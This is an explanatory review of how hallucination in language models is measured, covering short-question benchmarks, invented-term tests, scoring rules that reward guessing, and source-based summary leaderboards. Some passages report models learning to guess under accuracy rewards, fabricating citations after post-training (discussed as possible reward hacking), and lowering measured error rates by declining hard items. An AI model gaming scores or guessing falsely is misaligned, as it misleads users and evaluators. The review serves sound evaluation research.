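The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question gets 0. When the test was new, only three real models scored above zero, so a model that declined everything would have ranked fourth out of 36. The highest score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. Even among closed-book questions, the best model in one field was not always the best in another. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 first in business, and Grok 4 first in health and science.

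In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and revising others that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new version has 3,000 private questions, which models still answer without tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Net scores fell by two points on average, which the company attributes to the new selection of questions, not to a decline in the models.

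There is also a public sample. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical at launch, but Artificial Analysis had adjusted the sample so that the two would match, so this isn't strong evidence that the public questions are free of contamination. The launch scores do provide a baseline for later models. If one does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it may have trained on the public ones.

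The leading scores have risen quickly. On the current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. A year earlier, the highest accuracy on the original version was 39%. The gap between 79 and 67 implies that Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of the questions wrong, and the remaining 9% or so must be partly correct or declined. Of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, it therefore gets roughly 12 out of 21 wrong, a hallucination rate of 57%.

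Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so each model answers at most about 4% of the whole test wrongly. Both models give fewer false answers on this test than Claude Fable 5.2, whether measured by hallucination rate or as a share of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on net score because it gives so many more correct answers.

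LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, is in third place at 8%. According to Artificial Analysis, an earlier version of the results had another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, in first place at 1%. Models of that size can't store many specialist facts, so they probably decline to answer nearly every question. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't show whether a model can answer many questions correctly or very few, and a reader needs the accuracy figure to tell. Jackson and colleagues also warn that a model that looks reliable on these questions may not look reliable on easier or harder ones.

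### Questions about things that do not exist

Researchers can test abstention more directly by asking about something they have made up. Any description of it is false, so the grader doesn't need an answer key.

HalluLens contains two tests of this kind. For one, Bang and colleagues swapped parts of real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checked databases to confirm that the new names, such as "Penapis lusitanica", did not exist. For the other, they had language models invent businesses, events and products, and used a search engine to rule out real ones. The score is the share of questions to which the model responds as if the invented thing were real. The average score across the two tests was 86% for Mistral 7B, 42% for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta.

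Llama's result looks less impressive given how it did on PreciseWikiQA, where every question has an answer in Wikipedia. It declined 57% of those questions, while GPT-4o declined 4%, so Llama was cautious about real things as well as invented ones. Google's Gemma models are the clearest case of this problem. They did well on invented medicines because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or not, and that score alone could wrongly suggest that they recognised the fakes.

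*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) uses a much larger set of 62,411 invented terms and names. Jung and Gonen made them by recombining pieces of real ones, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Some of those left may still be real. Their web search on part of the set flagged 4.6% as existing, but removing those did not change the findings.

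The wording of the question strongly affected the results. Six widely used open models treated an invented term as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Newer commercial models showed the same pattern. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6% of invented terms when asked whether they existed and 42% when asked what they meant. A user who has come across a garbled term is more likely to ask what it means than whether it exists, so the higher figures are probably more relevant.

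When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B described a disaster in North Tarrytown, New York, that never happened. Hallucination generally fell as Qwen 3 models grew to 14 billion parameters, but rose again in the 32-billion version. A medical version of Gemma was wrong about invented medical terms much less often than the general version, while a medical version of Mistral was wrong more often than its general version.

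People seldom ask about concepts that researchers have invented, so the value of testing models on them depends on whether the results predict how models handle real questions. Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer questions about invented, rare real and common real concepts. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, the rates for invented and rare concepts had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common ones. This suggests that models treat rare real concepts, such as obscure diseases, much as they treat invented ones.

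The correlation, however, is with how often models answer, not with how accurate they are. The test can indicate how often a model will answer questions about unfamiliar subjects, but it gives much less information about how many of those answers will be false, because a model may describe a rare disease correctly, whereas any description of an invented one is wrong. Search also helps here. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web access often correctly declined to answer when a search for the invented term found nothing.

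### Recall, abstention and what the format leaves out

Short questions work well for testing whether a model can produce a given fact. The answers are brief, so researchers can also ask the same question many times and compare the results. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and found that the more often a model gave the same answer, the more likely it was to be right. They also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and the models consistently overstated it. Both findings would be much harder to get from essays, because no two essays cover quite the same facts.

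It is also easy to count how often a model declines to answer in this format, but that rate depends on the instructions as well as the model. When Epoch AI asked the SimpleQA Verified questions without added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" to compare what the models knew. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. AA-Omniscience instead uses an instruction that discourages guessing. Most chatbot users give neither instruction, so results obtained with either one don't show how often a model would admit ignorance to them.

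The grading doesn't cover much of what a model writes. Haas and colleagues tell their grader to consider only the part of a reply that answers the question and to disregard anything else unless it contradicts the stored answer. One model correctly named Sri Prakasa as governor of Assam until May 1949, then added that he had stayed until May 1950. Under these rules, the reply is marked correct even if the extra date is wrong. Replies that decline to answer can also contain ungraded errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had properly declined to describe an invented concept, and found false information about something else in 17% of them.

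In longer writing, such additions make up most of the text, and the model has to choose and connect them itself. A longer text also has more chances to contain an error. If each claim had an independent 98% chance of being right, about a third of articles with 20 claims would contain at least one mistake. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one wrong assumption can cause errors in several sentences. A model writing freely can also leave out what it doesn't know. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that give accurate short answers also write accurate long ones.

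The format also doesn't test how well a model uses sources. A model that recalls facts accurately might still summarise a contract badly, particularly where the terms conflict with what it learned in training.

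## Theory: how scoring rules reward guessing

A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" makes a model that guesses look better than one that admits ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests help hallucination persist, because developers choose and train models to score well on them. They separately prove that the first stage of training produces errors even when the training text contains none. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

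### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p if it answers and zero if it abstains. Answering is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even for a guess at a stranger's birthday, where p is 1/365. Beyond this scoring rule, the proof assumes only that some answer would score a point and that the goal is the highest expected score.

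*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature* version) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. When prompted never to abstain, GPT-5 mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often.

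### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to take points away for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores zero, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A test designer who wants models to answer only above some confidence t therefore sets t = L/(1 + L), which rearranges to:

- Penalty for a wrong answer: L = t/(1 − t)

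For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses an average of 0.6 points. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. Awarding t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

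Some school examinations have long penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same in the tests that developers already compete on, instead of in new hallucination tests, and stating the penalty in the prompt so that a single model can adjust to different penalties. If the penalty is hidden, a model tuned for a penalty of 1 will answer too often under a penalty of 9, and no imperfect model can be best under both.

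### Why the first stage of training produces errors

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the patterns in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which later stages, called post-training, turn into a chatbot. The proof about base models links writing valid statements to judging whether a statement is valid, which looks like an easier task.

Every plausible statement is either valid or an error. A classification test can draw half its items from the valid statements, in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half from the errors, at random. A language model can serve as the classifier without further training because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as "judged valid" if its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors.

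Every misjudgement on this test has a counterpart in what the model writes. An error judged valid is one that the model writes with probability above 1/E, at least twice the weight that the same error carries in the classification test. A valid statement judged invalid has a less direct effect. A well-calibrated model gives low-probability statements about the same total share of its output as they have in the training text. If there are few valid statements and many possible errors, the valid ones can't fill that share, and errors take up the rest. The result is a lower bound:

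- Error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the share of statements above the threshold in the model's output and the share in the training text. For a birthday, V/E is only 2/364, since there are two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. The birthday of someone the training text never mentions can't be inferred from patterns in the data, so judgements about it are no better than chance. With a misclassification rate of one half, the bound is close to 100% for such people if the training text always answers with a date.

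The number of facts that appear exactly once in a training text can be used to estimate how many facts it leaves out. If many birds in a survey belong to species seen only once, the next bird may well be a new species. By the same logic, which goes back to Alan Turing, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, a base model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong. A model could memorise the birthdays it saw once, so the errors may be about other birthdays. An answer missing from the training data cannot have influenced the model, so the proof in the supplement to the *Nature* paper can treat that answer as chosen at random after training ends.

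The exact bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, this term lowers the bound for a calibrated model by about 1.5 percentage points, to about 18%. With one million, it lowers the bound by almost 12 points, to 8%.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the training text contains no errors and that later questions come from the same distribution as those in training. The version about facts seen once also assumes that facts are random and unrelated, and that each has one correct answer and one way of writing it. Kalai and colleagues expect realistic conditions to produce more errors, but the theorem doesn't prove this. It also does little to account for some well-known failures. For example, models have often invented references, even though publications tend to be mentioned many times and few should appear only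 once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor fit between the model and the data could explain this.

The bound applies to calibrated base models, and post-training often makes them less calibrated. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

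### How influential benchmarks grade "I don't know"

To find out how common the guessing incentive is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the mathematics test MATH, Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, in which a model's software repairs must pass a set of tests.

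The exception was WildBench, in which a judge model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. The judge is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that has problems such as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer that "I don't know" could score below a partly false answer, though they did not test this.

The ten benchmarks were chosen for their influence and mostly measure general ability, so they can't show how all tests are graded. Several tests built to measure hallucination, including SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, record abstentions separately. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers give such tests less weight than the headline benchmarks. It is also unclear what a useful abstention would look like on some of the ten. For example, one item in IFEval, a test of following instructions, requires a summary of more than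 300 words without commas.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

The 2026 version tests the remedy on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues used a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. They asked whether each scoring rule would reward a developer for adopting this method. Under plain accuracy, the method lowered every model's score, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

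The penalty itself accounts for the reversal, since the double-checking method also raised all four scores when the same penalty applied but the prompt didn't mention it. Stating the rule also helped without the method, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. Models without the method abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

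Smaller models may not respond to the size of the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at a higher threshold.

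Abstention had little room to rise above 91%, but Moon found that it varied almost as little with the penalty in four other models, which abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions. A high abstention rate under a stated penalty therefore doesn't show that a model is adjusting its answers to the penalty. It may be reacting to the mention of abstention.

### What is proved and what is conjectured about training

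Accuracy-based scoring provably rewards guessing, and the lower bound for base models is proved under its assumptions. The claim that accuracy-based tests cause today's chatbots to hallucinate is a conjecture about how companies build them. It holds only if benchmark scores influence training or the choice of model, and this influence outweighs efforts to reduce errors. GPT-5 mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions, so a company can release a cautious model despite the incentive to guess.

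Training experiments support part of the conjecture. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models with different rewards. Llama 3.1 8B initially got 32.1% of questions right and 53.1% wrong, averaged over four question sets answered without documents. After training with a reward that treated abstentions as errors, it got 36.7% right and 63.3% wrong, with no abstentions. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, it got 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong. *KARL* (2026) also describes right-or-wrong rewards eliminating abstention in models trained on Natural Questions.

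These experiments show that a reward can teach a model to guess, but they used small models and short questions, and the researchers set the reward directly. Evidence from released models is harder to interpret. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models before and after post-training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi considers reward a possible but unproven cause, since models that have learned to follow instructions may simply supply citations when asked.

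Rewarding abstention too much causes the opposite problem. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics, rewarding both correct answers and "I don't know". The model began with 70% accuracy, so by their rule, it should keep answering if the reward for abstaining is less than 70% of the reward for a correct answer. The model never ended up declining nearly every question in runs below that threshold, but it did in runs far enough above it. Their rule has the same form as the penalty formula, with average accuracy in place of confidence in a single answer.

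*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that hallucination comes from the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, rather than from incentives. According to the paper, a transformer must always continue the text and has no internal sense of what it doesn't know, so only an outside fact-checker can make it abstain reliably. The first point is weak because "I don't know" is also a continuation. The second is too strong. Moon asked models whether their own answers were correct and used labelled examples to adjust the resulting confidence scores. When the adjusted confidence exceeded 0.75, 82% of the answers were right. But an adjustment fitted to one question set worked badly on another. This supports a weaker version of the objection, that models have some information about their own reliability but it doesn't transfer well between question sets.

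A model can also be wrong about something it knows. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. If a model makes such a mistake with high confidence, a penalty for errors gives it no reason to abstain.

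### Where the argument applies

The argument that scoring rules reward guessing applies best to short factual questions, because each has one right answer and declining to answer is clearly different from answering. It also holds when a model can search, since a guess still carries no penalty if the search fails. The incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests without an "I don't know" option.

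The formula is harder to apply to long answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography with one or more falsehoods as an error, but note that degrees of error would be more natural. If any falsehood counts as an error and t = 0.75, a model should refuse to write the 20-claim article from the previous section, even though nearly all its claims would be true, because only about two-thirds of such articles are free of mistakes.

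Applying the penalty to each claim avoids this, but a model can also leave out a doubtful claim, and whether that helps depends on the score. Suppose a summary contains nine supported claims and the model could add a tenth that is 80% likely to be supported. Adding it raises the number of supported claims by 0.8 on average, but lowers the share of claims that are supported from 100% to an expected 98%. Scoring by share therefore rewards saying little, which is the opposite of the incentive in a short-answer test.

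In conversation, a model can also give replies that are neither answers nor abstentions. It can say that a birthday is "sometime in autumn", call an answer a guess, or ask whether a question about phones means mobiles or landlines. A right-or-wrong grader may give all of these zero, which discourages them just as it discourages "I don't know", but the penalty formula doesn't define a score for them. Users also rarely state how confident they want a model to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a score under a stated penalty may not predict a model's caution in ordinary use.

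## Summarisation and other tasks with a supplied source

When a model must rely on a supplied document, a grader can look for errors by comparing the model's output with that document. Suppose a council notice reads "The library will close on 3 June for repairs and reopen on 3 September", and a model summarises it as "The library will close for three months while workers repair the roof." The three months follow from the dates, but the notice never mentions a roof. The grader can mark the roof as unsupported without knowing anything else about the library.

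### How the tests work

A researcher gives the model a document and a request, usually with an instruction to use only the document. A person or a judge model then checks whether the document supports the model's output, either sentence by sentence or as a whole. Many tests fail the entire output if a single statement lacks support, so their hallucination rate is the share of outputs with at least one unsupported statement.

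According to Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which ranks models by how faithfully they summarise, testing models on summaries of a supplied text avoids two problems. Outsiders don't know what text a model learned from, so they can't tell whether that text supports its answer to an arbitrary question. And building a program that could judge any answer without a reference would require solving the hallucination problem first.

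The grader still has to decide what follows from a text. In their 2020 study of news summaries, which supplied the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", Maynez and colleagues told annotators to accept paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article. In their example, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without stating that Obama holds it. A journalist might naturally write "President Obama", but a strict grader could mark the title as unsupported.

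### Added facts in news summaries

Maynez and colleagues collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four from automatic systems and one from the journalist. Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each summary. Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the system summaries with unsupported words were still true.

The systems produced unsupported content mostly by adding information that wasn't in the article. In the best system, 64.1% of summaries did this, and 16.9% misused information from the article. Some did both, and only 26.9% did neither. Another 7.8% were unfaithful to the article but true.

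The journalists' summaries did no better, with 76.9% containing unsupported material. Each summary was the opening sentence of a news story, and the "article" was the rest of the story, which often didn't repeat the facts in the opening. Maynez and colleagues presumed these additions were true and didn't check them. Training on thousands of such pairs had taught the systems to add facts. Their high error rates partly reflect this dataset and are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot adds facts to a summary.

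Maynez and colleagues also looked for an automatic substitute for the annotators. ROUGE, the usual measure of summary quality, counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Its correlation with the human judgements of faithfulness was at most 0.20, while a program that estimated whether the summary followed from the article reached 0.43. Current leaderboards use more capable programs to make much the same judgement. Maynez and colleagues warned that such a measure is easy to game, because a system that copies the first sentence of every document will always pass.

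### Short and long documents on the Vectara leaderboard

Vectara sells tools for building systems that answer questions from a company's documents. In 2023 it began a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarising, using 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles. Its detector, HHEM, compares each summary with the original and scores it from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. By August 2025, more than 20 models had hallucination rates below 2%, which made them hard to tell apart.

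Vectara therefore replaced the documents with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 24,000 English words. They cover subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology, and about half are complex. One, from a technical manual, explains how the voltages on a chip's pins determine how it starts up. The new prompt tells the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge, limits the summary to 20% of the original length, and gives the model a sentence to reply with if the text is unusable.

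Three models show how differently the change affected scores:

| Model | Old documents, August 2025 | New documents, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% at high effort, 4.9% at minimal | Above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |

GPT-5 at high effort had half the hallucination rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the old documents, but at least three times Flash-Lite's rate on the new ones. Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, led the new leaderboard at launch, while Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%.

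Vectara found that error rates rose with the length and complexity of the article. The effect of length may come partly from the scoring, since a longer summary has more chances to contain an error. A model that writes longer summaries can look worse even if each of its sentences is just as reliable. The prompt changed along with the documents, so comparing the two sets of results can't show how much of the increase comes from length alone.

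Vectara also changed which documents count towards a model's rate. On the old leaderboard, it scored every model on the same 831 documents, the ones that no model had declined. It now scores each model only on the articles that model summarised, so a model can lower its rate by declining difficult ones. To limit this, Vectara reports how many articles each model summarised, and its list of the best 25 includes only models that summarised at least 95%. Declining articles can still lower a model's rate within that limit. If a model declined 5% of the articles and had a rate of 3.3% on the rest, its rate would have been about 8% had it attempted the declined articles and failed on all of them.

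Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and one of its models came fifth on the old leaderboard. It also keeps the new articles private, so outsiders can't check the verdicts.

### How FACTS Grounding penalises vague answers

FACTS Grounding, the part of Google's FACTS suite that supplies documents, also uses texts of up to 32,000 tokens but has a wider range of requests. People wrote the requests for documents from finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. Each asks the model to summarise the text, answer a question or rewrite the text. In one, a user who has seen news of window-washing robots asks how they work and what will happen to current window washers. Every request comes with an instruction to answer only from the document.

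Cheng and colleagues report that the writers had to avoid requests that called for creative writing, expert knowledge, mathematical or logical reasoning, or interpretation of an author's tone or intent. These exclusions make it easier to judge whether the source supports a response. A short story based on a company report is supposed to contain things that the report doesn't, and a correctly calculated total may appear nowhere in the original. But the exclusions also remove much of what professionals do with documents. An analyst who asks how much a company's costs grew between two quarters needs arithmetic, and a high score on FACTS Grounding is weak evidence that the model would get it right.

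Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, separately decide whether the source supports every claim in a response and whether the response addresses the request. For example, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a report, and the model replies that it is clean and renewable but has some challenges. The report supports these claims, but the reply leaves out the costs, the limits on location and the effects on wildlife. The judges disqualify such a reply, and it counts as inaccurate. Vectara's scoring has no equivalent step, so a vague summary can pass.

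Scores in late 2025 ranged from 29.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Subtracting these scores from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate, because some responses failed for being unhelpful rather than for making unsupported claims.

### How far automatic judges agree with people

Leaderboards of this size depend on automatic judges, so their results are only as good as the judges. Cheng and colleagues compared theirs with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published accuracy figures imply that people considered 252 of the responses supported and 68 unsupported, and that the two judges did as follows:

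| Judge | Unsupported responses caught, of 68 | Supported responses wrongly failed, of 252 | Share of all responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 64% |

People passed 79% of the responses. Gemini passed a similar share only because it wrongly failed about as many supported responses as it wrongly passed unsupported ones. It passed more than half of the unsupported responses. If a model never strayed from its documents, the judges could only make the first kind of mistake. If they did so at the same rates as before, Gemini would pass 83% of that model's responses and GPT-5 73%, for an average score of 78%. The best real score, 74.2%, may therefore be closer to the practical maximum than a comparison with 100% suggests.

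Agreement can be much worse on difficult cases. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected summaries by ten models from Vectara's original leaderboard, concentrating on passages where five popular detectors disagreed about most of the summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled 750 summaries of 75 passages. Bao and colleagues then scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the share of sound ones that it passes, so random guessing gives 50%.

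The best detector, which used GPT-4o and divided each summary into separate claims before checking them, reached 62.3%. When GPT-4o judged whole summaries, it scored 52% to 56%, depending on the prompt. HHEM-2.1, the detector behind Vectara's original leaderboard, scored 55.3%. The detectors were mostly too lenient. Bao and colleagues analysed the mistakes of 13 detectors, and for nine of them, more than 70% of the mistakes were passing a summary that contained a clear and unwelcome hallucination.

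These figures are low partly because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which detectors had disagreed, including several of the detectors they later tested. These detectors would do better on ordinary summaries, though Bao and colleagues put their accuracy on two earlier collections below 80%. Even a small detector error rate matters when the models being compared make very few mistakes. If a detector wrongly fails 2% of sound summaries, a model that makes no mistakes will have a measured hallucination rate of 2%, higher than the leading models' rates on Vectara's old leaderboard.

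People also found the task hard. When the FaithBench annotators worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 0.75 for the clearest categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but it was lower when borderline cases were included.

Detectors that are unreliable on single summaries might still rank models correctly, because many of their mistakes average out over hundreds of documents. The FaithBench annotations give this some support, since the human ranking of the ten models was broadly similar to Vectara's. But a better judge may produce a different order. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes FaithJudge, a judge model that is given examples of errors people marked in other models' responses to the same source. This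 brought its verdicts noticeably closer to human ones. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists error rates of 12.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort and 9.8% for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. On Vectara's old leaderboard, o3-mini was far ahead, at 0.8% against 7.7%. The two leaderboards also use different tasks and documents, so the judge may not be the only reason for the reversal.

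### Translation, data records and retrieved passages

Other source-based tasks can reveal errors that a summary test misses. A translation, unlike a summary, should keep everything in the original. If a medicine leaflet tells patients to take two tablets a day with food, and the model's translation drops "with food", a check for unsupported statements won't catch the omission, because the leaflet supports every word that remains. The omission might be acceptable in a summary, but it is an error in a translation. A translation test therefore has to check for omissions as well as additions, and its graders need to know both languages.

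Graders can judge support more precisely in data-to-text generation, because they can check a team's wins and losses against two cells of a table. The older scoring method compared the output with a text that a person had written from the same data. Like the BBC summaries, that text could contain details missing from the source. If a sportswriter mentions an injury that the table doesn't record, a system can score better by inventing an injury than by mentioning none. Maynez and colleagues cite a 2019 measure, PARENT, that addresses this by checking the wording of both texts against the table.

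In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds, along with the user's question. The passages may be irrelevant, contradict one another or not contain the answer, a difficulty that summarisation lacks. RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs published in 2024 in which people labelled the unsupported parts, covers question answering from retrieved passages, summarisation and data-to-text generation. Researchers can use it to test whether a detector that works on summaries also works on the other two tasks.

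RAGTruth supplies the passages, which separates the model's own errors from those caused by a bad search. Users of a complete system are exposed to both. If the search returns last year's list of fees, the model may report it faithfully and the user will still get the wrong fee. A low hallucination rate on fixed passages therefore reflects only part of the risk of getting a wrong answer.

Vectara argues that its summarisation results are a good indicator of how accurate a model will be in a RAG system, because a model in such a system mostly summarises search results. This is plausible when the search results contain the answer. When they don't, the model has to detect that the answer is missing and report this to the user, which summarising an article seldom tests.

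### Do these tests measure obedience?

A model can fail a source-based test by stating something true, as when it answers "Paris" although the document places the Olympics on Mars. It has ignored the instruction to use only the document, but it hasn't invented anything. For this reason, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) argue in *HALLUHARD*, a test of long conversations, that source-based tests depend so much on the ability to follow instructions that they may not cleanly measure a tendency to hallucinate.

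The FaithBench labels show that a model's ranking can depend on which unsupported statements count as hallucinations. Annotators called an unsupported statement benign if it was true or sensible enough for a reader to accept or welcome, questionable if people might disagree about whether it was a hallucination, and unwanted if it was clearly a hallucination and not benign. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 48% of its summaries, which tied it for third place among the ten models. When benign and questionable statements also counted, its rate rose to 83% and it fell to seventh. In 21% of its summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition. A test with a single category for unsupported content would count these additions the same as unwanted hallucinations, and would rank Claude 3.5 Sonnet below some models that had unwanted hallucinations in more of their summaries.

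Models also make errors that a failure to follow instructions doesn't explain, such as attaching the right figure to the wrong company. Every model in FaithBench had more summaries with unwanted hallucinations than summaries whose worst fault was a benign one. The systems that Maynez and colleagues studied learned the task from examples rather than instructions, yet 17% to 20% of their summaries misused facts from the article.

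A defender of these tests can also reply that users of document tools need a model to obey the source. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a lease requires, and the lease sets 45 days. A model that answers "30 days" because that is common in other leases has failed, even if it is right about other leases. A test that combines accurate reading with obedience is reasonable for a company choosing software to read contracts or medical records.

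This reply is convincing for that purpose, but it doesn't answer Fan and colleagues' objection, which is about measuring a general tendency to hallucinate. It also covers only some uses of documents. Someone who pastes in a hospital letter and asks what it means probably wants the model to explain terms that the letter doesn't define, and a strict test would penalise a correct explanation. Reporting contradictions, false additions and true additions separately would serve both kinds of user. FaithBench comes close to reporting them this way, while Vectara combines them in a single rate.

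### What a low rate leaves open about memory

Vectara's own results give reason to doubt its description of summarisation as "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". In August 2025, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 3.7% on the old documents. The rate was 3.9% for Llama 3.1 405B, which has nearly 700 times as many parameters, and 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.1. A model as small as Qwen3-0.6B can't store many facts, but a short news article already contains nearly everything that a summary of it needs.

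A low error rate on these tests therefore doesn't show that a model will recall facts correctly when no document is available. For example, in scores published by the University of Hong Kong, OpenAI's o3 received 100 for avoiding unfaithful output but 49 for avoiding factual errors.

A low error rate on summaries also does not show that a model will admit ignorance. Summary tests nearly always supply enough material to complete the task, so the model rarely has to decide whether it knows something. It does have to decide when a user asks about a particular city's tenancy law without attaching any text, and its record on summaries gives little indication of whether it will decline or guess.

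## Long answers and conversations

Chatbot users often ask for several paragraphs, or ask a series of questions, without supplying a document that a grader could check the replies against. A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so researchers have to divide it into parts before they can count the errors. In a conversation, each reply also builds on earlier ones, which may contain mistakes.

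### Splitting an answer into claims

Most current tests of long answers adapt a method that Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in *FActScore* (2023). A grader divides an answer into atomic claims and checks each one against a chosen reference work. The score for the answer is:

- Precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

A model's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it answers, leaving out any that it declines.

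Graders have to check units smaller than a sentence because sentences are often partly right. In ChatGPT's biographies of real people, the average sentence contained 4.4 claims, and 40% of sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. If graders fail every mixed sentence, a mostly accurate biography can score the same as a mostly invented one. Min and colleagues give an example of two biographies, with 66.7% and 10% of their claims supported, that would both score zero. Graders could instead label a sentence "partly supported", but they tend to disagree about when the label applies.

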